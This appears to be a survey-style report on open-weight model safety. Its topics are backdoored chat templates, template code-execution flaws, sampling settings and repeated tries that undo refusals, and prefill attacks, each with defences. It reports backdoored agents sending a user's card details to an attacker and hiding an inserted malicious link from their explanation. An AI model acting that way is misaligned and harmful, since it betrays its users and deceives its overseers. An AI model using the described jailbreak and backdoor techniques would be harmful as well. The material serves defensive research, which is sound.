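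The choice of software made little difference. The researchers repeated the factual test with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four widely used programs for running open-weight models. Accuracy with the trigger was below 10 percent in all twelve combinations. Without the trigger, the tampered template changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. This is expected, because all four programs run the same template before the model receives any input.

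These experiments show that someone other than the operator can control the model's input, and the consequences depend on what the model can do. None of them tested whether a hidden instruction can make a model answer dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Agents with a tampered template

An agent can act on a hidden instruction as well as repeat it. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Agent Security Bench adds an attacker's tool to the agent's normal ones and checks whether the agent uses it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. On AgentDojo, the success rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8 percent.

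| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, not triggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

The results vary far more than those for factual questions. On Agent Security Bench, gpt-oss-20b chose the attacker's tool in 17.2 percent of runs even with the original template, so the backdoor accounts for only about half of the rate measured when the trigger was present.

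Qwen3-8B was the most resistant model on both benchmarks, but it rarely refused. In about 46 percent of the AgentDojo episodes where the attack failed, its reasoning dealt only with the user's task, not the hidden instruction. In another 28 percent, it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, and in 15 percent it got the attacker's account number wrong. The researchers conclude that its low attack success rate comes from how it happens to reason and is not a safety property. They gave the other two models a more complete instruction, so the three models' rates are not strictly comparable.

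The benchmarks' own defences against prompt injection helped little in practice, because they are designed for text that arrives in messages and tool results.

Two demonstrations with real agent software show what a single tampered file could do. In the first, a web-browsing agent running Qwen3-14B bought items from a mock shop. In all four triggered runs, it sent the customer's card details (invented for the test) to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three runs without the trigger. The second used OpenHands, a platform for programming agents. When triggered, the agent inserted a link to the attacker's script into the web application it was building and left the link out of its explanation, so the harm could spread to people who had never used the model. There were few runs, but the backdoor also stayed inactive without its trigger in the larger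 benchmarks.

No one knows how often this happens outside experiments. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) lists the number of tampered templates in circulation as an open question.

### Templates that run code on the server

A malicious template can also attack the server without involving the model. Much of the software that fills in templates is written in Python, and Jinja2 gives a template access to Python objects. Unless the software restricts this access, a template can use those objects to reach functions that run commands on the machine. The attacker can then read files, steal access keys or install other programs.

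In May 2024, this flaw was disclosed in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to *CVE-2024-34359 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), the library ran the template from the model file without a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. The attack only required a user to load a malicious file and start a chat. *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10. It lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected and 0.2.72 as the first fixed version.

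Two years later, SGLang turned out to have the same flaw in its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. The security researcher Stuart Beck discovered it, according to The Hacker News (2026). CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published an advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, on 20 April 2026. If an operator had loaded a malicious model file, a request to the reranking function ran the attacker's code. CERT/CC recommended a sandbox and noted that SGLang's maintainers had not responded. The project adopted the sandbox on 29 April, and version 0.5.11 contains the fix, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*.

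The flaw could return because each program for running models fills in templates with its own code. A fix in one library doesn't protect the others, and a single program may have several functions that each need a sandbox.

### Why a sandbox does not stop hidden instructions

A sandbox blocks certain operations, such as a template's access to Python's dangerous functions, and raises an error instead of running the code. Developers can also test a template by running it in the sandbox and checking for this error, according to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-GGUF-101*, a rule for a model-file scanner.

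The sandbox would not block a template backdoor, because the backdoor only checks whether a message contains a phrase and writes text into the prompt. Legitimate templates use the same operations to add instructions for tools or reasoning. The harm comes from the meaning of the added text, which a sandbox does not assess. A server with both fixes above would therefore still run the templates from Fogel and colleagues' experiments.

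Banning conditions from templates would also be a poor solution. It would break tool use and reasoning modes, and an attacker could still add an instruction that applies to every conversation, although ordinary testing would be more likely to reveal it. Fogel and colleagues recommend controlling who writes templates instead of restricting what templates can do.

### Comparing the template with the original

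A template is readable text, so tampering is much easier to find there than among billions of weights. An operator can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that computes a fingerprint of each template and, if the two differ, lists the added or removed lines. Their backdoors took fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds, so they are easy to miss when reading the whole file, but a comparison shows them immediately.

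The operator has to check the template in the downloaded file itself. TechIntelPro reports that a repository can display a clean template online while the file contains a malicious one.

The comparison shows that two templates differ, but not whether the difference is malicious. Many companies add their own system prompts or safety rules, and Fogel and colleagues expect so many false alarms that they consider the check impractical at scale. False alarms are a serious problem for a site with 180,000 repositories, but much less so for an operator that uses a few models, can read the lines that differ, and knows which changes its own staff made.

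The researchers suggest that large sites scan automatically for suspicious combinations, such as a condition on the user's words followed by new text in the system message. Such a scan would have caught their two test files, but they concede that an attacker who expects it could disguise the pattern. Pillar Security has released a free scanner and sells a product that checks templates, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

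Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the tampered files that the researchers uploaded and later removed. After the researchers contacted the company in June 2025, it decided that the issue was not a vulnerability in its system but said it would consider it in future versions. The developers of LM Studio, an application for running models on one's own computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. Neither company has committed to a fix, so checking the template is currently up to whoever runs the model.

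### Signatures, fixed versions and replacement templates

A digital signature would spare operators much of this work. A developer signs a file with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the file since. Fogel calls on model developers to sign their templates and considers adoption, not technology, the main obstacle.

When a volunteer compresses a model's weights, the file changes, so the developer's signature on the original release cannot verify the volunteer's copy. A separate signature on the chat template would remain valid, because the template is a short text that volunteers can copy unchanged. But a signature shows only who approved a template, not whether its instructions are harmless. A company that changes the template for its own use would need to sign the new version itself.

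Operators can also pin a version, which means recording a file's fingerprint and loading only files that match it. This prevents someone from replacing a file after the operator has checked it. It doesn't help if the first download was already malicious, because the server will keep loading that file.

A more thorough remedy is to ignore the template in the file and supply one from a trusted source. Some programs accept a separate template when the server starts. Fogel and colleagues use this method to load the tampered template in their instructions for repeating the web-shop demonstration. The replacement has to match the layout the model learned in training, since a mismatch can make the model's answers worse or prevent it from answering.

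Only the operator should be able to choose the template. vLLM's server let callers send their own with a request, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) warns that an attacker could use this to exhaust the server's processor or memory and cause an outage. Blocking dangerous functions does not by itself prevent this, because a template can loop for a very long time using only permitted operations.

A clean template does not prove that the weights are genuine. Someone who uploads a changed template could also have altered the weights, and these are hard to compare with the developer's release because compression changes the numbers. An operator who needs assurance about both can download the developer's original files and convert them personally instead of relying on a volunteer. This takes more storage and work, and the operator must still trust the developer.

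### Protective instructions in the template

Fogel and colleagues point out that the template's position also makes it a useful place for safeguards. Users who can only send messages cannot change it, and it runs before the model processes any text that might manipulate it. They wrote a template that removes text resembling speaker markers from the user's message and labels the rest as untrusted. They tested this template, alone and with a system prompt about safety, on seven models, using 100 jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless factual questions for each. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts each model refused.

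| Model | No addition | System prompt | Protective template | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
| Phi-3.1-mini | 63% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

With both the template and the system prompt, the average refusal rate rose from 61 to 73 percent. The template alone raised it to 69 percent and the system prompt alone to 67 percent. With only 100 attempts per model, that difference is too small to show which works better. On Llama-3.1-70B, the combination did worse than either addition alone. The models refused almost none of the harmless questions, but these were plain factual questions, so the test does not show whether the template would make models refuse harmless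 requests that sound dangerous.

A protective template guards against users who send harmful messages, but not against a distributor who tampers with the file. It protects only the copies whose operators keep it.

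## How much do sampling settings and repeated tries change whether a model refuses?

Even with the intended template and tokens, whether a model refuses depends partly on chance, because the software usually draws each token at random. In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing only decoding settings such as temperature could undo refusals in the open-weight models of that time. Later studies disagree about how much temperature matters. Higher temperatures make a model's decisions less consistent, but they often shift the average refusal rate by only a few percentage points. Repeated tries can have a much larger effect, because an attacker needs only one harmful answer.

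### How randomness can undo a refusal

After safety training, a model still assigns some probability to tokens that begin an answer to a dangerous question. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model begins with a refusal 98 percent of the time and with an answer 2 percent of the time, a ratio of 49 to 1. Doubling the temperature reduces the ratio to its square root, 7 to 1, so the model begins with an answer 12.5 percent of the time. Halving the temperature squares the ratio, so the model almost never begins with an answer. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding, and the model refuses.

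A high temperature also gives more weight to thousands of unsuitable tokens, so the text can turn into nonsense. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that newer sampling methods avoid this by adjusting the cut-off for unlikely tokens to how spread out the probabilities are. These methods are useful for creative writing, where people want varied but readable text, but they also keep harmful answers readable.

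### Mixed results on temperature

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench*, a collection of 440 plainly worded unsafe requests on 44 topics. They ran six models at temperatures 0 and 0.7 and found almost no difference in the share of requests fulfilled, which changed by at most five percentage points for any model. Four models fulfilled slightly more requests at temperature 0, and two slightly fewer.

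Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used the same requests and the same two temperatures to test a Llama model with one billion weights and a Mistral model with seven billion, before and after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The Llama-based models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. Even for Llama, the results for individual models overlapped widely. In the most extreme case, copies that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning fulfilled from 73 to 82 percent of the requests, so a researcher who had trained only one copy could have drawn a different conclusion about temperature.

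In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest increase in attack success rate, here the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse. They varied temperature, top-p and top-k on two reasoning models trained to decide whether to refuse before starting to reason. The rate generally rose as any of the three settings allowed more randomness. Temperature had the strongest effect, especially on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that disguise harmful requests.

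The type of prompt probably explains part of the disagreement. If a plain request makes a model a million times more likely to open with a refusal than not, doubling the temperature still leaves a refusal a thousand times more likely. If a disguise has already reduced the odds of a refusal to 49 to 1, the same change reduces them to 7 to 1. The range of temperatures tested also matters. Xie and colleagues and Fraser and colleagues both stopped at 0.7, below the range in which Chen and colleagues saw the steepest rise.

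### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's average refusal rate can also stay the same while its responses to many individual requests change. For example, the rate doesn't change if the model starts to answer ten requests that it used to refuse and starts to refuse ten that it used to answer.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models each of 876 plain harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label.

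| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The average over the four models rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1, but full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of answers. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to help with the request. Both findings can be true because a model can occasionally refuse a request that it usually answers.

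Many of the changes were between refusing and helping partially. Across twenty answers each, 24.9 percent of requests got mixed labels, but only 11.4 percent did when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the models refused requests about self-harm very consistently. Much of the instability therefore came from requests where the models' training left the boundary unclear.

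Howard and colleagues tested a much higher temperature, 2.0, on seven open-weight models, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. They first recorded which of 2,650 prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt. On average, 91.9 percent of the answers to refused prompts were still coherent refusals. But depending on the model, between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Not all of these answers were harmful, because the test also contained harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which a model may have been wrong to refuse.

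### From one try to many

Let p be the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer on a single try. A try fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1 percent of the time and refuses otherwise. If each try is independent, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A developer who tests the prompt only once has a 99 percent chance of seeing a refusal, and so will probably miss this risk.

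The formula holds for a single prompt but gives the wrong result when p is an average over many prompts. Suppose a tenth of the prompts in a test fail 10 percent of the time and the rest never fail. The average is again 1 percent. After 100 tries per prompt, the attacker has broken nearly all of the vulnerable tenth and none of the others, which is only about 10 percent of the prompts.

Real failures are concentrated in this way, though less neatly. In Howard and colleagues' test, about 8.1 percent of sampled answers were no longer coherent refusals. If every prompt had shared that probability, ten tries would have changed the outcome for 57 percent of prompts, well above the measured range. Part of the difference is because some of those answers were gibberish. Larsen's data show the same pattern, with only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of a request and a model (13 percent) producing full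 compliance at least once in twenty tries. For those that did, the median expected number of tries needed was only two.

Repeating a prompt adds little when the model usually answers it or never does. Repetition matters most when the model has a small chance of failing to refuse, because a short test tends to miss such failures.

### Estimating the risk of a thousand tries from a hundred

Developers can rarely test every prompt thousands of times, so they have to extrapolate. The obvious method is to estimate p for each prompt from a few tries and put it into the formula. This underestimates the risk because it sets p to zero for every prompt that has not yet failed. A prompt with a p of 0.1 percent has a 90 percent chance of producing no failures in 100 tries, but a 63 percent chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

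*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how p is distributed across all prompts. The paper assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1 depending on its two parameters, a and b. Its average is a / (a + b). The number of harmful answers in a fixed number of tries then follows a Beta-binomial distribution, and software can find the a and b that best fit the observed counts. A prompt with no harmful answers still contributes to the fit, as evidence that its p is small.

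The expected share of prompts that remain unbroken after N tries is

E[(1 − p)ᴺ] = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)) ≈ C · N⁻ᵃ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is a constant that depends on a and b. The approximation holds for large N. The smaller a is, the more prompts have a p close to zero, and the more slowly the unbroken share falls.

The next table applies these formulas to four invented sets of prompts, each with an average p of 1 percent. Trying each prompt once would give the same expected result for all four sets.

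| How p varies between prompts | Broken after 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every prompt | 9.6% | 63.4% | Nearly 100% |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 99 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| 10% for a tenth of prompts, 0% for the rest | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

To predict the share of prompts still unbroken after N tries, Feng and colleagues multiply the share still unbroken after n real tries by (n / N)ᵃ. If 20 percent remain after 100 tries and a is 0.4, they predict that 20 × 0.1⁰·⁴, or about 8 percent, will remain after 1,000.

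They tested the method on *best-of-N* attacks, in which the attacker repeats a request with a new variation each time and needs only one success. Both the variations and the sampling add randomness. The test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and covered three ways of varying them and two target models. The table compares the measured share of requests that succeeded at least once in 1,000 tries with the share predicted from 100 tries, using one of the two automated judges.

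| Target | Variation | Measured | Obvious method | Beta method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Text added by a trained model | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Random changes to letters | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rewriting by a reasoning model | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text added by a trained model | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random changes to letters | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
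| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewriting by a reasoning model | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Across both judges, the Beta method was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the obvious method by 12.04. The Beta method's largest error was about 6 points.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters did worse than the trained model's additions on the first try but better by the fifteenth. A developer who compares attacks on a single try can therefore prepare for the wrong one.

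The fitted a and b describe one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so a developer who changes any of these has to measure again.

### Does the same curve hold for ten thousand tries?

If the approximation above is right, every tenfold increase in tries shrinks the unbroken share by the same factor. Biroli (2026) disputes this in *Escaping Alignment*. In experiments with up to 10,000 tries per prompt, the unbroken share fell faster and faster, so a curve fitted to the first hundred tries underestimated an attacker's eventual success. Feng and colleagues' results may reflect the same problem, since their predictions were too low in nine of twelve comparisons and too high in only two.

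Biroli's alternative borrows from the physics of particles that cross energy barriers. The probability that one variation of a prompt produces an unsafe answer is

p = exp(−c − h / T), or 1 if that is smaller

Here c is a barrier fixed for each prompt, h is an additional barrier that changes with each variation, and T is the temperature. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across prompts: the average and spread of c, the average and spread of the prompts' sensitivity to variation, and the correlation between c and that sensitivity.

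Biroli fitted these numbers to 100 variations per prompt on two Qwen models and predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000. Beyond the fitted range, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. Biroli's method was also more accurate with a stricter judge, and when it was fitted to half of the prompts and tested on the other half. The two methods were equally accurate for a few hundred tries on the smaller Qwen model, so the simpler Beta method may be good enough for most tests.

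Neither method works far beyond the point where only the hardest prompt in the test remains unbroken, because the curve then depends on that prompt alone. Other researchers had reported that the unbroken share eventually starts to fall exponentially, but Biroli argues that this is an effect of small test sets. Among subsets of the 400 prompts, the exponential fall began later in larger subsets.

Biroli's formula may also explain why temperature matters more for some models than for others. Suppose a prompt has a p of 1 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 2, p rises to 10 percent if the barrier consists entirely of h, the part that weakens with temperature, but stays at 1 percent if it consists entirely of c, the part that doesn't. With c at 2, p rises to 3.7 percent. In Biroli's fits, the barrier was mostly h for Llama-3.1-8B and mostly c for Gemma-2-9B. This is consistent with Larsen's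 table, where Llama's answers became unstable much faster than Gemma's.

The comparison is only suggestive. Larsen tested a newer Gemma model and measured label changes rather than harmful answers. Biroli mostly created variations by adding noise to the model's embeddings, which a user of a hosted model cannot do, and adjusted the amount of noise for each model. The study did not include Mistral, so it cannot directly explain Fraser and colleagues' result. It did test the role of temperature on 100 prompts, using results at temperature 1 to predict those at four other temperatures. The prediction errors were at most about a quarter of those from a version in which temperature weakens the whole barrier.

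### Small judging errors also accumulate

Repeated tries give both the model and the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, it will report at least one "success" in 100 tries for 63 percent of prompts, even if the model never does anything harmful.

Judge error is a serious concern in Biroli's study. The main judge flagged 4.4 percent of answers as unsafe, while the stricter one flagged 0.3 percent of the same answers. In a manual check of 500 answers from one Qwen model, only 14 percent of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent for the stricter judge. The shape of the curve held up under both judges, but the height of the barriers depended on the judge. Biroli therefore warns against reading the fitted numbers as rates of real harm.

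Feng and colleagues' high success rates have the same weakness. Both of their judges are automated, and on GPT-4.1-mini the two disagreed by up to four points after 1,000 tries. The experiment shows that the method can predict a judge's results, but it doesn't test how many people would get dangerous help.

### Failures at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers less random but does not prevent failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent the same prompts to a small Gemma model 100 times at each of three temperatures. The share of failed answers, which included harmful ones and missing refusals, was 5.5 percent at temperature 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1. Most of the failures at temperature 1 would therefore have occurred without deliberate randomness.

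These averages combine prompts that fail every time with prompts that fail occasionally. In a second experiment, Broadwater gave about 225 prompts to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, three times each at temperature 0. In 81.7 percent of the prompt-model combinations there were no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. Greedy decoding does not protect against a prompt that always fails, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it reliably.

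Some prompts get different answers at temperature 0. In Larsen's test, between 5 and 12 percent of requests received mixed labels, partly because of small numerical differences in how the server computes the scores. The judge also caused some of the mixed labels by labelling identical answers inconsistently. On Qwen2.5-7B, at least 9 of the 81 requests with mixed labels had received five identical answers.

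Broadwater increased the number of answers per prompt to 100 at temperature 0, and collected fewer at higher temperatures. The failure rates of models that had looked similar with three answers then differed by up to a factor of two. Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure rate rose with the number of samples before levelling off. This is hard to interpret, because the expected share of failed answers does not depend on the number of answers collected. The share of prompts that have failed at least once must rise instead, and a developer should report the two figures separately.

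### What fixed settings can achieve

An operator can stop callers from changing the temperature, as Anthropic does on its recent models. Attackers then can't benefit from a higher setting, but they can still repeat a request, and if the fixed temperature is 1, the model samples a new response each time.

Fixing the temperature at 0 would make repeating an identical request nearly pointless, but it would also make the model less useful for creative writing and for methods that compare several answers to the same question. An attacker could still change the wording slightly on each try, as in the best-of-N attacks.

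Howard and colleagues propose a compromise, refusal-gated decoding, in which the server begins each answer greedily and checks whether it starts like one of the model's usual refusals. If the text keeps matching, the server returns the greedy refusal; otherwise it discards the text and samples a new answer at the caller's temperature. Most answers stop matching within a few tokens, so the median delay for answered prompts grew by 2.2 to 4.3 percent. Writing out a complete greedy answer first would nearly double the delay.

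At temperature 2, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. The models still sampled as requested on at least 98.1 percent of the prompts they would have answered under greedy decoding. The researchers also tried separate classifiers that screen prompts in advance. These preserved a similar share of refusals, but on one collection they forced greedy decoding on up to 77 percent of the prompts the model was willing to answer.

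The method also makes repetition less useful, because the decision depends on the prompt alone. If the server detects the greedy refusal, sending the same prompt 100 more times should produce the same refusal. Attacks can still succeed if the refusal has an unfamiliar opening, if the model doesn't refuse the prompt under greedy decoding, or if the attacker rewords the request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also skip the check.

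### Rate limits and training

A rate limit reduces the number of tries, n, but doesn't change the chance that each try succeeds, p. If p is 0.1 percent, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries but only a 1 percent chance in 10 tries. Rate limits help most when the model rarely fails to refuse. No limit that ordinary users would accept could make much difference for the prompts in Larsen's test that needed a median of two tries.

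The operator also has to decide which requests a rate limit counts. Limiting all requests burdens honest users who send many, while limiting similar refused requests targets repetition more directly. Both depend on how well the operator can link requests to the same person. None of the studies above tested a rate limit, so its effect in practice is an open question. It also can't restrict repeated tries on downloaded weights.

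Training that lowers p, the chance that a single try succeeds, protects both hosted and open-weight models until someone changes the weights. An attacker has an even chance of success after ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) tries. This is 69 tries when p is 1 percent and about 6,900 when p is 0.01 percent, so reducing p by a factor of 100 means the attacker needs about 100 times as many tries.

Training can greatly reduce how often a model gives unsafe answers. In Biroli's fits, the typical probability of an unsafe answer was about one half for the original Qwen2.5-7B and about 1 percent for the version trained to follow instructions and refuse, although the main judge's errors inflate both numbers. Chen and colleagues' training reduced attack success against a reasoning model with seven billion weights from 64.4 to 18.8 percent on WildJailbreak and from 66.0 to 5.4 percent on StrongREJECT, whose requests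 are more direct. But this is one of the two models on which attack success still rose with temperature, so its refusals still depended on the sampling settings.

Developers also have to consider how p varies between prompts. Biroli's model predicts that, for the same average barrier, a wide spread of barriers makes a language model less safe against an attacker who tries a few times, because some prompts have very low barriers. It makes the model safer against an attacker who tries a very large number of times, because some prompts have extremely high barriers. Which of two language models is safer can therefore depend on how many times an attacker can try.

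### Reporting risk at a stated number of tries

A refusal rate means little unless it is reported with the number of tries and the sampling settings. Xie and colleagues list safety benchmarks that use temperatures from 0.01 to 1, so the benchmarks' published figures are not directly comparable.

The number of answers a developer needs depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what a model usually does, a few are enough. Larsen compared the label of a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B with the most common label among five at the same temperature. They agreed 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1, where the majority of three answers agreed 94.8 percent of the time. (This overstates the reliability a little, because the smaller samples are part of the five.)

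Measuring rare failures requires far more tries. If a prompt never fails in 100 tries, a developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its chance of failing on each try is below about 3 percent. Fitting a Beta distribution to results from many prompts gives a better estimate for the whole set, though not for any single prompt.

Feng and colleagues also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to break 95 percent of the requests. From 200 tries per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations of attack and model, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. This number is easier to compare with an operator's limits than a success rate at an arbitrary number of tries.

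The operator of a hosted model can report the risk for the number of tries it allows, at the default temperature. Nobody limits the tries or the temperature for an open-weight model, so its developer would have to publish results for several values of both.

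## What happens when the caller writes the start of the answer or dictates its format?

A caller who writes the start of the answer (a prefill), or who dictates a format that leaves no room for a refusal, can get harmful answers from models that would otherwise refuse. Safety training mostly affects how a model begins its answer, and in both cases the model cannot choose that beginning. An operator can stop accepting prefills. Fixed formats are harder to give up because many applications depend on them, but an operator can let a refusal override the format.

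### Why the first words matter

A model computes the scores for each token from all the tokens before it, including those of its own answer. Once an answer begins with a refusal, more refusal is the likeliest continuation, and once it begins with help, more help usually is. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(begins to comply) · P(carries on | has begun)

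Suppose a model begins to comply with a dangerous request 1 percent of the time and, once it has begun, goes on to give a harmful answer 80 percent of the time. It then gives a harmful answer in 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8 percent, of cases. If the caller supplies the compliant beginning as a prefill, the first factor becomes 1 and the rate rises to 80 percent. A higher temperature or repeated tries make a compliant beginning more likely but don't guarantee it.

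Ordinary tests measure only the product of two rates: how often a model begins to comply and how often it then continues. Another model might begin to comply 80 percent of the time but continue in only 1 percent of those cases. It would also give harmful answers 0.8 percent of the time, but a prefill would raise that only to 1 percent. A developer who never tests with a prefill could not tell the two models apart.

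### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

When the caller writes the start of an answer, real models have mostly carried on from it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from the Gemma family, with versions that had not been through safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96.1 percent of its answers with one of two stock phrases.

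The versions without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent (Llama) and 85.4 percent (Gemma) of the instructions. When the researchers started each answer with the first words of a refusal, these rates fell to at most 16.4 and 14.1 percent, whichever opening they used. The models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

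To find out whether safety training had done much more than this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that another model had written and measured, at each position k,

Dₖ = KL(P_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

Here x is the request, y is the harmful answer, and Dₖ is the distance between the two models' predictions for the next token. The distance was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the model without safety training would.

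Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model produces, and once nearly all its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, hardly any harmful beginnings are left to penalise.

### Training a model to recover

The remedy they propose is to train on exactly those unnatural examples, in which a refusal r follows the first k tokens of a harmful answer h. The training minimises

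α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

The second term pairs ordinary instructions x′ with the original model's answers y′ to keep the model useful. α is 0.2. In half of the safety examples, k is zero, which gives a normal refusal. In the rest, k is drawn at random from 1 to 100. Training with only 256 harmful requests sharply reduced the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is the share of test requests that got a harmful answer.

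| Length of the prefill | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model lost little usefulness. In an automated comparison, its answers beat a reference model's 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. The success rate of an attack that varies the sampling settings also fell, from 54.9 to 11.3 percent on the same requests, as one would expect if that attack works by producing an unusual beginning to the answer.

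Later methods also extend protection further into the answer, with uneven results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses the tokens of a harmful answer at each position. Between tokens 20 and 100, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as after standard training. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) was not designed for prefill, but it reduced average attack success on five models from 49.6 to 21.7 percent. The attacks still succeeded on at least 83.5 percent of requests to one of the five, Llama3-8B.

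*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that training cut the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B from 96.1 to 16.4 percent. Before the training, 145 of the model's answers discussed safety, but 136 of those were still harmful. In another comparison in the study, prefill still succeeded 44.5 percent of the time after training, so the size of the improvement depends on the test.

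A model can continue a harmful answer even while its activations show that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and read the model's activations there. These activations clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference grew clearer as the answer got longer. The difference was much less clear in the activations at the last token the model had written. A server could use the signal at the inserted marker to stop a harmful answer midway.

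### Fifty open-weight models

These remedies have not made recent open-weight models safe against prefill. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026) reported tests of 50 models from six providers. The researchers used 179 plainly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried each with 23 kinds of prefill in five versions. They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, the same number of tries, to separate the effect of the prefill from that of repetition. An answer counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated it strongly helpful for the harmful purpose.

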